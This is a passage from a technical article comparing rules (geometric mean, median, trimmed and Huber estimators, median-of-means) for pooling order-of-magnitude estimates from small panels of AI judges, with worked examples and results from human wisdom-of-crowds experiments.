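The uncorrected total is 13% lower than the unbiased one, and the total corrected with the log-normal factor is about 4% higher. The unbiased estimator adjusts for the small number of measurements and for how far each day's streamflow lies from their centre. In *Estimating constituent loads*, Cohn, DeLong and colleagues (1989) recommend it over simpler methods, provided the log-linear model is correct.

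Correcting the pooled estimate is harder for panels of AI judges than for rivers because the judges' errors have heavier tails. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) warns that when the data are not log-normal, outliers inflate σ², and the exp(σ²/2) factor then scales up every estimate. Smearing is less affected, but its factor is still an arithmetic mean of ratios of true to estimated values. If a team has 100 test items and the pooled estimate for one is 1,000 times too low, that item alone adds 10 to the smearing factor, while an estimate 1,000 times too high adds almost nothing.

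A single factor can also leave a persistent error if the right factor varies from case to case, as *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) notes. If judges are more erratic about month-long tasks than about hour-long ones, a common factor will correct the long tasks too little, and those tasks make up most of the total. A team with enough data could calculate separate factors for short and long tasks.

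### Why disagreement among judges is a poor stand-in for σ

The σ in the formula measures how far the truth lies from the pooled estimate. Most teams don't know the truth for most of their items, but using the spread of the judges' answers instead can inflate the correction. For the panel of five, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is about 3.0, which gives a correction factor of about 91 and a corrected estimate of 226,000 minutes. That is almost two years of work and nearly three times the plain arithmetic mean. One extreme answer has raised both the geometric mean and the correction factor.

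Disagreement among estimates can also be much smaller than their error. If a team samples one model five times and gets 2 hours every time, the spread and the correction are both zero, even if the task takes 10 hours. Estimates from Epoch AI's three models correlate at 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale. If the 2.5-fold gap between their highest and lowest estimates came from independent draws from a log-normal, σ would be roughly 0.55 and the correction about 16%. But part of that gap may come from one model consistently giving higher estimates than another.

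By comparison, if the typical error of METR's judge, a factor of two to three, is treated as one standard deviation, the correction is 1.3 to 1.8. Epoch AI cautions that METR's check doesn't apply directly to Epoch AI's numbers, because Epoch AI's judges saw code changes and METR's saw transcripts of whole sessions. So nobody knows the right correction for Epoch AI's totals, and it can't be worked out from how closely the judges agree.

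Human figures are often guesses too, so comparing estimates with them needs some care. Cognition found that roughly half of the remaining disagreement between its model and its users came from differences between users, who work at different speeds and estimate differently. Real differences in speed belong in σ if the bill depends on who does the work, but errors in the users' guesses don't. If those guesses scatter evenly around the true times on a logarithmic scale, their total is too high, and some of the 1.4 gap would come from the users instead of the model.

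### When a typical time is enough

Sometimes the geometric mean is better even when a team has real measurements. METR's *time horizon* is the task length at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR measures these times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the duration.

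In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR explained that these times vary a lot and that using the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. It listed this choice among several judgement calls that could change a time horizon by a factor of 1.25 or more. Another is leaving out failed attempts. METR does this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X would increase the measured task lengths.

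These times vary because some engineers take longer than others, not just because of measurement noise. An employer who hired people at random from METR's pool to do every task would need the arithmetic mean to predict the wage bill. METR instead uses the times to place tasks on a difficulty scale that spans a factor of roughly 10,000, and it mainly wants to measure how fast AI agents move along that scale. If using the arithmetic mean raised every task's estimated time by 25%, every time horizon would rise by 25% and the doubling time would stay the same. At the long-run rate in METR's note, one doubling every six to seven months, a 25% difference amounts to about two months of progress.

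## How do the rules behave with a handful of judges and one wild answer?

Epoch AI pools three judges, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* pools five simulated experts. In panels this small, one judge's far-too-high answer can cause a large error even when the rule is designed to estimate the right quantity. *Robust Statistics, Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) calls a rule's precision on clean data *efficiency* and its resistance to outliers *robustness*. Improving one usually reduces the other.

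A judge's log error on an item has two parts, an *item-level error* that all the judges share and a *residual* that differs from judge to judge. Combining the judges' answers can cancel only the residuals. Suppose the residuals are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude. Independence is an optimistic assumption for language models, which often make the same mistakes.

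### When every judge behaves

The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so its log error has variance σ²/n for n judges, whatever the shape of the distribution. The median's variance depends on the shape. For normal residuals, the National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation* give the median's standard deviation as 1.1602 times the mean's at three judges, 1.1976 times at five and 1.2137 times at seven. The third column below shows the squares of these ratios divided by n.

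The fourth column is for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. According to *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), people's log errors are closer to this shape than to the bell curve. The column's values come from integrating over the exact distribution of the middle estimate.

| Judges | Geometric mean | Median, normal residuals | Median, Laplace residuals |
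|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333σ² | 0.449σ² | 0.319σ² |
| 5 | 0.200σ² | 0.287σ² | 0.176σ² |
| 7 | 0.143σ² | 0.210σ² | 0.118σ² |
| Large n | σ²/n | 1.57σ²/n | 0.5σ²/n |

With normal residuals, the median of five judges is about as precise as the geometric mean of three and a half. If the spread is 1 OOM, one standard deviation of chance error is a factor of 10 for a single judge, 3.4 for the median of five, and 2.8 for their geometric mean. The difference between the two rules is small compared with the improvement either makes over a single judge.

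With Laplace residuals the order reverses, and in a large panel the median needs only half as many judges as the geometric mean for the same precision. With three judges the two rules are nearly tied, and which is better depends on the measure of error. The National Bureau of Standards found that the mean of three Laplace draws gives narrower confidence limits than the median at the 95%, 98% and 99% levels, even though the median has the smaller variance. With five draws, the mean's limits are still narrower at 98% and 99%.

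The median is not the best rule for Laplace residuals either. Tukey, in *A Problem of Berkson, and Minimum Variance Orderly Estimators*, used it as an example of an estimator that is efficient in the limit of large samples but does not have the smallest variance at any finite sample size. With five judges, dropping the highest and lowest logarithms and averaging the other three gives a variance of 0.161σ², which is lower than that of the median or the geometric mean. With normal residuals, the same rule gives 0.227σ², which is between the variances of the geometric mean and the median.

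AI judges' errors may have fatter tails than either a normal or a Laplace distribution. The log errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's collection of answers to Fermi problems were too heavy-tailed for a normal distribution. They didn't fit a Laplace distribution centred on zero either, because their mean absolute size was almost twice the median, compared with 1.44 times for a Laplace. The collection mixes models and questions of very different difficulty, which fattens the tails by itself, so the residuals within one panel could have thinner tails.

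### Why the raw mean is so erratic

The arithmetic mean of the raw estimates is far less stable than any of these rules. Let s be the spread in natural-log units, which is 2.3 for a spread of 1 OOM. The mean of a log-normal quantity X is exp(μ + s²/2). Its square is also log-normal, with both μ and s doubled, so the mean of X² is exp(2μ + 2s²). Dividing that by the square of the mean leaves exp(s²), and therefore

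variance of X ÷ (mean of X)² = exp(s²) − 1.

At a spread of 1 OOM, the variance of one estimate is about 200 times the squared mean, so its standard deviation is about 14 times the mean. Averaging 30 judges divides the standard deviation by √30, to about 2.6 times the mean. Bringing it down to 10% of the mean would take about 20,000 judges.

| Spread | Standard deviation ÷ mean, 5 judges | Standard deviation ÷ mean, 30 judges |
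|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 OOM | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 1 OOM | 6.3 | 2.6 |

The standard deviation also doesn't show how lopsided the errors are. At a spread of 1 OOM, 88% of estimates lie below the mean of the distribution. Just over half of all five-judge panels contain no estimate above it, so their arithmetic mean is too low. The rule is right on average only because an occasional panel contains an enormous estimate and overshoots. A team that asks about one item will probably get an answer below the mean, with a small chance of one far above it.

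### How many bad answers a rule can take

The calculations so far assume that every judge draws from the same distribution, but sometimes a judge answers in the wrong unit or misreads the question. The usual measure of protection against such answers is the *breakdown point*. For small samples, Rousseeuw defines it as the smallest share of the answers that, when replaced by arbitrary values, can move a rule's result arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one bad answer is enough. The median of five has a breakdown point of 3/5, so it tolerates two bad answers. No rule whose result shifts and scales with the answers can do better than the median, because once most of the answers are bad, there is no way to tell from the answers alone which ones are good.

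The panel from the earlier sections shows the difference. Suppose the fifth judge's 400,000 should have been 6,700 minutes, so the corrected estimates are 200, 500, 800, 3,000 and 6,700. Now suppose the judge who answered 500 makes a mistake instead.

| Rule | Corrected panel | 500 becomes 500,000 | 500 becomes 500 million | 500 becomes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2,240 | 102,000 | 100 million | 2,140 |
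| Geometric mean | 1,100 | 4,400 | 17,400 | 280 |
| Median | 800 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 800 |
| Geometric mean after dropping one from each end | 1,060 | 2,520 | 2,520 | 780 |

If one of five answers is 3 OOM too high, the average of the logarithms rises by 3/5 of an OOM, which multiplies the geometric mean by about four. The median moves only to the next estimate up, but in this panel that estimate happens to be almost four times higher, so the median rises almost as much as the geometric mean. The median does better when the error grows to 6 OOM, because it stays at 3,000 while the geometric mean rises to 17,400.

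The last column shows that the arithmetic mean is less sensitive than the geometric mean to an answer that's far too low. Such an answer barely changes the arithmetic mean, because an estimate can't fall below zero. The geometric mean averages logarithms, which have no lower limit, so a very low answer distorts it as much as a very high one.

In a small panel, a rule that deletes any judge more than three standard deviations from the geometric mean never removes anyone, because a wild answer also inflates the standard deviation. In a sample of n values, the largest possible distance from the mean is (n − 1)/√n standard deviations. That is 1.8 for five judges and 2.85 for ten, so the rule needs at least eleven judges to remove one.

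Rousseeuw gives an example of ten people's incomes on a logarithmic scale, nine of them ordinary and the tenth about $4 million. The tenth is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the usual test doesn't flag it. Its distance from the median is 31 times a robust estimate of the spread. Including it raises the geometric mean from about $21,000 to $36,000, while the median rises by only about 2%.

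### Trimming, winsorising and the Huber estimator

Several rules try to keep most of the geometric mean's efficiency and most of the median's protection against outliers. All of them work better on the logarithms of the estimates than on the raw values. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Robust statistics* (2001) warns that robust methods assume a roughly normal distribution with a few outliers, and will mislead on markedly skewed data. Raw order-of-magnitude estimates are markedly skewed, but their logarithms are usually much less so.

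Trimming drops the same judges on the raw and logarithmic scales, because both put the estimates in the same order. Only the average of the remaining estimates differs. Trimming one judge from each end of the original panel (200, 500, 800, 3,000 and 400,000 minutes) gave 1,430 minutes on the raw scale and 1,060 on the logarithmic scale.

Teams should state how many judges they drop, because a percentage can be ambiguous in a small panel. A common convention multiplies the share by n and rounds down, so a 20% trim of five judges drops one from each end. Rousseeuw multiplies the share by n − 1 instead, which gives 0.8 and drops nobody. With three or four judges, dropping one from each end leaves the median.

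A *winsorised mean* keeps all the judges but moves the extreme estimates inward. Winsorising one estimate at each end changes 200 to 500 and 400,000 to 3,000, and the geometric mean of the five values is then about 1,120. With five judges, trimming or winsorising one estimate at each end protects the result against one wild answer but not against two on the same side. The median protects against two.

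Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how often judges give wild answers. Suppose residuals are normal with a spread of 0.5 OOM, except that one answer in 20 is off by a further 3 OOM, equally often in either direction. With five judges, the root-mean-square log error is about 0.37 OOM for the geometric mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.28 for the trimmed mean in log space. The geometric mean beats the median only if fewer than about one answer in 75 is wild. That is a low rate for language models answering hard Fermi problems, though perhaps not for strong models estimating the length of an ordinary coding task.

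Trimming always drops the outer estimates, even when they are perfectly reasonable. The *Huber estimator* acts only on estimates that are far from the rest. The Royal Society of Chemistry describes it as repeated winsorising. Here are the steps for the original panel, with the spread held fixed after step 2:

1. Take the base-10 logarithms, which are 2.301, 2.699, 2.903, 3.477 and 5.602, and find their median, 2.903.
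2. Find each logarithm's distance from the median: 0.602, 0.204, 0, 0.574 and 2.699. The median of these distances is 0.574. Multiply it by about 1.5 to turn it into an estimate of the standard deviation, 0.861.
3. Set limits 1.5 of these standard deviations either side of the centre, at 1.612 and 4.195. Move any logarithm outside the limits to the nearest one, so 5.602 becomes 4.195.
4. Average the five logarithms, which gives 3.115.
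5. Centre the limits on the new average and repeat steps 3 and 4 from the original logarithms until the average settles. It settles at 3.168, or about 1,470 minutes.

If the fifth judge had answered 4 billion, the result would still be 1,470. The wild answer still raises the estimate, but only by a limited amount. Rousseeuw reports that, in large panels with normal residuals, the Huber estimator has an efficiency of 96.5% with limits at 1.5 standard deviations and 95% with limits at 1.345. The median's efficiency is 64%.

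The original recipe also re-estimates the standard deviation after every round, which goes wrong in this panel. The first round moves the centre upwards, so the upper limit rises and the winsorised wild answer rises with it. From the second round on, each new standard deviation is larger than the last, which raises the upper limit further until it passes 5.602. The procedure then winsorises nothing and returns the plain geometric mean, 2,490.

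The software described in Dittrich's *Fast Robust Estimation in Very Small Samples* (2026) avoids this feedback by fixing the spread at the start, following a method that Rousseeuw and Verboven proposed in *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002). It also replaces Huber's sharp limits with a smooth curve, and returns the median when there are fewer than four values and the spread is unknown. With three judges, the median distance in step 2 is always the smaller of the two gaps between neighbours. Two judges who happened to agree closely would therefore make the estimated spread tiny and leave the third with almost no influence.

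Round numbers cause a similar problem in larger panels. If three judges out of five answer exactly 1,000, the median distance is zero and the limits have no width. The median is a reasonable fallback there. Other robust rules can also fail in small panels. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs, performs well in large samples. With four judges, however, it equals the plain average, so one wild answer can ruin it.

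### Median-of-means, for teams with many samples

A team that needs a total or an expected cost wants the arithmetic mean, even though that mean is unstable. If it can draw hundreds of samples, it can use *median-of-means*:

1. Split the n samples at random into k groups of equal size.
2. Take the arithmetic mean of each group.
3. Take the median of the k group means.

With median of means, a few enormous samples can distort only the means of the groups they land in, and they have limited effect on the final median as long as those groups are a minority. The method is the same as the arithmetic mean when there is one group, and the same as the median when each group has one sample.

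Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove a guarantee that needs only a finite variance. Let SD be the standard deviation of one raw estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group mean has at least a 3/4 chance of being within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean. The median of the group means can miss by more than that only if at least half of the groups do, which has a probability of at most exp(−k/8). For a failure probability δ, the team therefore uses k = 8 ln(1/δ) groups, rounded up, and the error is at most

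SD × √(32 ln(1/δ) ÷ n).

For the plain mean, the corresponding limit is SD × √(1/(nδ)), and Lugosi and Mendelson note that this is essentially the best guarantee the plain mean can have without stronger assumptions. With 1,000 samples and a failure probability of one in 1,000, median-of-means needs 56 groups, and its error is at most about 0.47 SD, against 1.0 SD for the plain mean. The two limits are equal at a failure probability of about one in 160, and at one in 100 the plain mean's limit is slightly lower.

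These guarantees are weak for order-of-magnitude estimates because the SD is so large relative to the mean. At a spread of 0.5 OOM, 0.47 SD is 78% of the mean, and at 1 OOM it is more than six times the mean. Small groups also bring back a downward bias. At a spread of 1 OOM, just over half of all groups of five contain no estimate as high as the true mean, so the median of many such group means is too low.

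The method doesn't help a panel of five, and a team with a few dozen samples would probably do better to pool in log space and apply a correction based on test items, as Duan's smearing estimate does. Lugosi and Mendelson also give a guarantee for a version of the trimmed mean, but that version trims a smaller share as the number of samples grows. A fixed 20% trim of raw, right-skewed estimates converges to a value below the mean, so drawing more samples won't remove the bias.

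### Two judges, even panels, zeros and negative answers

With two judges, the median equals the arithmetic mean, and the log-space median equals the geometric mean. If the answers are 200 and 400,000 minutes, these give 200,100 and about 8,900. Neither is safe, because one judge may be wrong and the two numbers don't show which. With normal residuals, moving from the geometric mean of two judges to the median of three lowers the variance only from 0.5σ² to 0.449σ², but it also protects the estimate from one bad answer.

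After that, the median's precision and protection improve at alternate steps.

| Judges | Variance of the log-space median, normal residuals | Bad answers it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.449σ² | 1 |
| 4 | 0.298σ² | 1 |
| 5 | 0.287σ² | 2 |
| 6 | 0.215σ² | 2 |
| 7 | 0.210σ² | 3 |

A fourth judge cuts the variance of the median by a third, because the median now averages two estimates, but it adds no protection against wild answers. A fifth judge adds some, but barely improves precision. So there is no strong reason to prefer an odd number of judges, provided the team averages the middle two estimates on the logarithmic scale when the number is even.

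With an even number of judges, some definitions of the median take the lower of the middle two estimates instead of averaging them. This always returns a number that some judge gave, but with four judges and a spread of 1 OOM, it is too low by 0.3 OOM on average, a factor of two.

If one judge answers 0, the geometric mean is 0 whatever the others answered, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common repair is to add a small constant to every estimate before taking logarithms and subtract it at the end, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. For the estimates 0, 200, 500, 800 and 3,000, adding 0.01 gives 75, adding 1 gives about 190, and adding 100 gives 450. The median is 500 and needs no constant. Dropping the lowest and highest estimates before taking logarithms gives about 430.

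The right treatment depends on where the zero came from. If a judge rounded a ten-minute task down to 0 hours, the team should ask again in minutes. If the software wrote a zero because a model refused to answer, the team should leave it out of the pool and count it as a missing value. For some quantities, such as the number of successful attacks in a year, zero is a real possibility. It then makes more sense to ask each judge how likely the number is to be above zero and how large it would be in that case, and to pool the two sets of answers separately.

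A negative duration or count is an error, and the team should discard it, but a difference can be negative. If a task takes 10 hours without AI and 12 with it, the time saved is −2 hours, which has no logarithm. The team can take the median of the raw differences, since finding it only requires sorting them. It can also ask each judge for both times and pool the ratios. In this example the ratio is 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, which has a base-10 logarithm of −0.08.

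## Which rule has come closest to the truth for human crowds?

No single rule has been closest to the truth for every crowd. When people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude, the geometric mean and the median have been far more accurate than the arithmetic mean in some experiments and less accurate in others. They were less accurate mostly because people tend to underestimate large quantities.

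### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the 787 legible guesses had a median of 1,207 pounds and that the true weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found a copying error in each figure. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, the same as the arithmetic mean of the guesses.

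The guesses were so close together that the choice of rule hardly mattered. Half of them lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, and their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, or 0.02 OOM. In a log-normal crowd with that spread, the mean would exceed the median by less than two pounds. Here the mean was 11 pounds below the median, because the low guesses were further from the median than the high ones. Trimming the extremes would have moved the mean towards the median and made it slightly less accurate.

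Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. When a reader of *Nature* named Hooker pointed out that the mean was probably closer to the truth, Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that the verdict of a ballot had to be the median, a point about voting that has no bearing on accuracy.

Galton also complained that the mean gives cranks a voting power "in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Kao, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018, *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*). This objection matters more when guesses vary widely. The ox-weighing contest attracted few cranks, and Galton thought the sixpenny fee had deterred practical jokers.

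### Six questions with wider answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography, population and crime, and paid them for answers within 40% of the truth. The table shows how each rule did on the students' first answers, which they gave before seeing anyone else's, with log errors in brackets.

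| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 (+1.16) | 132 (−0.14) | 130 (−0.15) |
| Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 (+0.43) | 338 (−0.34) | 300 (−0.39) |
| Inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 (+0.42) | 8,178 (−0.09) | 10,000 (0.00) |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 (+0.63) | 174 (−0.06) | 170 (−0.07) |
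| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 (+0.20) | 285 (−0.35) | 250 (−0.41) |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 (+1.16) | 6,039 (−0.19) | 4,000 (−0.37) |
| Average size of log error | | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The arithmetic mean was typically off by a factor of almost five, the median by 1.7 and the geometric mean by 1.6. The geometric mean beat the median on five of the six questions, though never by much. The arithmetic mean was always too high, and the other two were always too low. If the answers were log-normal, the ratios of arithmetic to geometric mean imply spreads of about 0.7 to 1.1 orders of magnitude, dozens of times the spread of the guesses about the ox.

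Lorenz and colleagues also compared the crowd's answer with each student's own. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than a student's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was closer in 77.1%. They give no such percentage for the median.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first uses distance on the ordinary scale, which penalises high answers more, and the second uses the logarithmic scale. This explains part of the gap between 21.3% and 77.1%. The log errors in the table don't have this problem, and they still favour the geometric mean.

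Lorenz and colleagues removed ten values from their laboratory data before the analysis. Five came from one person who had apparently confused metres with kilometres and whose answers were 1,000 times the next largest. Another four were "fun moves", absurdly high answers that people entered to see how far they could push the group's average. Leaving such values in would have made the arithmetic mean look far worse, but one answer five orders of magnitude too high raises the geometric mean of 144 answers by only 8%.

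The Rough Type blog post *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds* objects that this success belongs to the statisticians and not to the crowd, because they picked a formula that worked after seeing the ordinary average fail. A reader added that anyone who already knows the correct way to aggregate has more or less solved the problem. The charge of manipulation seems overdone, since the arithmetic mean is a choice of formula too. But it is fair to ask whether a rule that looks good on six questions also works on others.

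### How far people underestimate large quantities

The low medians in Zurich fit a wider pattern. Jayles and colleagues plotted the median of the log estimates against the logarithm of the true value for 98 questions from an earlier experiment and 36 questions of their own. The slope of the line was 0.91 for the earlier questions, and 0.88 and 0.91 for the two halves of the new set. In round numbers,

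median log estimate ≈ 0.9 × log₁₀(truth).

If the truth is 1,000, the median answer is about 500. If the truth is a million, it is about 250,000, and if the truth is a billion, it is about 126 million, or about an eighth of the truth. Dividing the median log estimate by 0.9 reverses the shrinkage. For example, a crowd median of 250,000 has a base-10 logarithm of about 5.4, and 5.4 ÷ 0.9 = 6, the logarithm of a million.

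Jayles and colleagues used the corrected value to choose which estimates to show participants, who could then revise their own. Showing the estimates nearest to the corrected value improved the group's accuracy more than showing random estimates or those nearest to the median.

The correction can also serve as an aggregation rule. Applied to the six Zurich medians, it lowers the average absolute log error from 0.23 to 0.17, slightly below the geometric mean's error. It improves the estimate for assaults from 4,000 to about 10,050, close to the true 9,272, but it raises the almost perfect estimate of Zurich's population gain from 10,000 to about 27,800. The correction is a line fitted across many questions, so it reflects the typical bias, and the bias on a particular question can be quite different.

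The correction also depends on the unit, which matters for durations. It raises a median of 100 hours to 167 hours, but if the same median is given as 6,000 minutes, it becomes about 15,800 minutes, or 263 hours. A team that wants to correct its judges this way would have to fit both the slope and the intercept of the line to estimates in its own unit.

Jayles and colleagues use the median as the centre because people's log estimates have a Laplace shape. The evidence for that shape comes partly from an earlier experiment by much the same group, reported in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020). In it, 180 people estimated 32 quantities, from the number of objects in a picture to astronomical events. Each type of question had a characteristic spread of answers, which was widest where people knew least.

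When each question's log errors were divided by that question's spread, a Laplace distribution fitted them better than a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails. Without this step, the errors pooled across questions looked like a Cauchy distribution.

The case for a Laplace shape is not settled. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* tested whether the log estimates for each of 32 items followed a bell curve, and could not reject it for 84% of them. But such a test can easily miss a moderate departure, so this result may be compatible with the evidence for a Laplace shape.

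### Rules with a built-in correction

Kao and colleagues took the idea further by modelling the spread of the guesses as well as their centre. They showed 812 people one jar each, holding 54, 139, 659, 5,897 or 27,852 objects. The guesses for every jar were roughly log-normal. With J as the true number, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the natural logarithms followed two straight lines:

μ = 0.87 × ln J + 0.68

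σ = 0.16 × ln J − 0.30

For the jar of 659, these lines give a median of about 560 and an arithmetic mean of about 735. For the jar of 27,852, they give a median of about 14,500 and a mean of about 35,500. The actual mean was too high for four of the five jars, and the actual median was too low for four. Kao and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between the mean and the median.

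They then proposed three rules that use the lines in reverse:

- The *corrected median* finds the J whose predicted median matches the crowd's. A crowd median of 560 gives (ln 560 − 0.68) ÷ 0.87 = 6.49, which converts back to 660 objects.
- The *corrected mean* does the same with the predicted arithmetic mean, exp(μ + σ²/2).
- The *maximum-likelihood rule* tries many values of J and chooses the one whose predicted log-normal makes the whole set of guesses most probable. It treats the spread as evidence too, because a wide scatter of guesses suggests a large number of objects.

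In simulations, each new rule was closer to the truth than each of five standard rules (the arithmetic mean, median, geometric mean, a trimmed mean, and the average of the mean and median) in 58% to 78% of runs. The simulations considerably favored the new rules because they drew guesses from the same fitted lines that those rules use. When Kao and colleagues drew from the real guesses, the results were weaker, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard rules.

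The corrections also need training data. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood rule overtook the geometric mean and the median after about 20 training guesses, but needed 80 to beat all five standard rules. With real guesses, the new rules needed about 200. They also assume that people answered alone. When simulated people revised their guesses in response to one another, the maximum-likelihood rule did much worse on large numbers, while the corrected mean barely changed. This could also matter when AI judges read one another's answers.

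For crowds as small as most AI panels, the ranking of the rules depended on how close an answer had to be to count as accurate. With four guesses at the size of a set of 22,026 objects, the geometric mean was the least likely of all eight rules to come within 40% of the truth and the most likely to come within 75%. It usually came out too low, often by more than 40%. It rarely missed by more than 75%, because an answer that is too low by a given factor has a smaller percentage error than one that is too high by the same factor.

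### When two errors offset each other

The arithmetic mean is higher than the median, and people's medians are often too low, so the two errors cancel if they are the right size. If a crowd's estimates are log-normally distributed, we can calculate exactly when the mean is closer to the truth than the median.

Let μ now stand for the crowd's log bias, the average of ln(estimate ÷ truth), which is negative when people guess low. Let σ be the standard deviation of the same logarithms. In a large crowd, the median and the geometric mean both end up with an error of μ in natural-log units, and the arithmetic mean ends up with μ + σ²/2. The mean is closer when

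|μ + σ²/2| < |μ|.

Squaring both sides and cancelling μ² leaves μσ² + σ⁴/4 < 0. Dividing by σ² then gives

μ < −σ²/4.

The mean is closer to the truth than the median only when the median is too low by more than about 0.58 times the square of the spread, with the error and the spread both measured in orders of magnitude. The mean is exactly right when the median is too low by twice that amount.

| Spread | The mean beats the median if the median is too low by more than | The mean is exactly right if the median is too low by |
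|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM | 0.05 OOM, a factor of 1.1 | 0.10 OOM, a factor of 1.3 |
| 0.5 OOM | 0.14 OOM, a factor of 1.4 | 0.29 OOM, a factor of 1.9 |
| 1 OOM | 0.58 OOM, a factor of 3.8 | 1.15 OOM, a factor of 14 |

When guesses are fairly close together, the mean is the better rule even if the median is only slightly too low. Kao and colleagues' lines give the 27,852-object jar a spread of 0.58 OOM and a median 0.28 OOM too low. At that spread, the mean has the smaller log error if the median is more than 0.19 OOM too low, and here the mean is only about 0.11 OOM too high. In Zurich, the arithmetic mean came closest only on the question about rapes. The geometric mean for that question was one of the two lowest relative to the truth, and the arithmetic mean was 3.6 times as high, or 0.20 OOM above the truth.

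Simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared a plain average with one that gives a single person extra weight. The plain average did better when the spread was small and the crowd underestimated, and worse when the spread was large or the crowd overestimated.

A win of this kind is fragile, because better guesses can make the combined answer worse. Suppose a crowd has a spread of 1 OOM and a median 14 times too low, so its arithmetic mean is exactly right. If the same people learn enough to halve their spread but not enough to remove the bias, the mean becomes about seven times too low. If they lose the bias but keep the spread, it becomes 14 times too high. The formula describes large crowds. With five judges and a wide spread, the arithmetic mean usually falls short of its long-run value, so the offset is typically smaller.

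The errors cancel only if the judges guess low. Language models overestimated the times for the Cybench hacking challenges, and the arithmetic mean's upward pull adds to the bias of judges who guess high.

### Crowds for which the geometric mean did worse

The geometric mean of a set of positive numbers is never higher than their arithmetic mean, so whenever the arithmetic mean is too low, the geometric mean is at least as far off. This explains many of the cases in which the geometric mean has done worse.

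Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, gave 144 participants 15 seconds to handle each of four jars of coins worth between 22 and 29 euros. Before they were told anything about the contents, people guessed about 7 euros too low on average. The arithmetic mean and the median did about equally well, and the geometric mean was slightly further from the truth in almost all cases. Trimming made a negligible difference. The spread of the log errors was a bit under 0.2 OOM, so the rules could not differ much.

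The differences were larger in a 2007 blog test. Grimmelmann suspected that people guessing huge numbers are really guessing the number of zeros, which would favour the geometric mean, and asked readers to guess the capacity of a tanker. Laboratorium's *And the Results Are In* lists all 14 answers, which ranged from 10,000 to 200 million, while the true figure was 170 million.

| Rule | Answer | Log error |
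|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57.2 million | −0.47 |
| Median | 22.5 million | −0.88 |
| Geometric mean | 8.5 million | −1.30 |

Twelve of the 14 readers guessed too low, and the highest guess was only 18% above the truth, so no outlier pulled the arithmetic mean too high. A low outlier did pull the geometric mean down. Without the guess of 10,000, it would rise from 8.5 million to about 14 million. The logarithms had a spread of about 1.3 OOM. Under the log-normal formula, the arithmetic mean is closer to the truth at that spread if the geometric mean is more than about 1 OOM too low, and it was 1.3 OOM too low. But these guesses were not log-normal, because their logarithms had a long tail on the low side. Their arithmetic mean was only about seven times their geometric mean, far less than the formula would predict.

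Grimmelmann had taken the idea from an experiment in which the law professor Cass Sunstein asked colleagues to guess the weight of the space shuttle's fuel. The answer was about 4 million pounds. The median guess was 200,000, which was 20 times too low, and one enormous guess pulled the mean up to 55 million, which was 14 times too high. Grimmelmann thought the geometric mean had probably come fairly close there, but only because the outlier happened to be the right size, and no longer expected the geometric mean to have a consistent advantage.

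Each of those tests used a single question. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for improving wisdom of the crowd aggregation* (Yeung, 2014) reports a broader test, in which 101 people estimated the populations of 20 US metropolitan areas. Yeung asked each person for a figure that the true population was equally likely to be above or below. The crowd's arithmetic mean had an average normalised error of 26% and beat all but two of the participants. The median had an error of 58% and beat 62% of them. The geometric mean was worse than both on every measure of error.

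The higher of these averages had the smaller error even though normalised error usually favours low answers, probably because most people guessed far too low. People ranked the cities well but used different scales, so some people's estimates were many times larger than others' across the whole list. Yeung's model estimates each person's scale and corrects for it, which cut the average error to 21%, a modest improvement on the plain mean.

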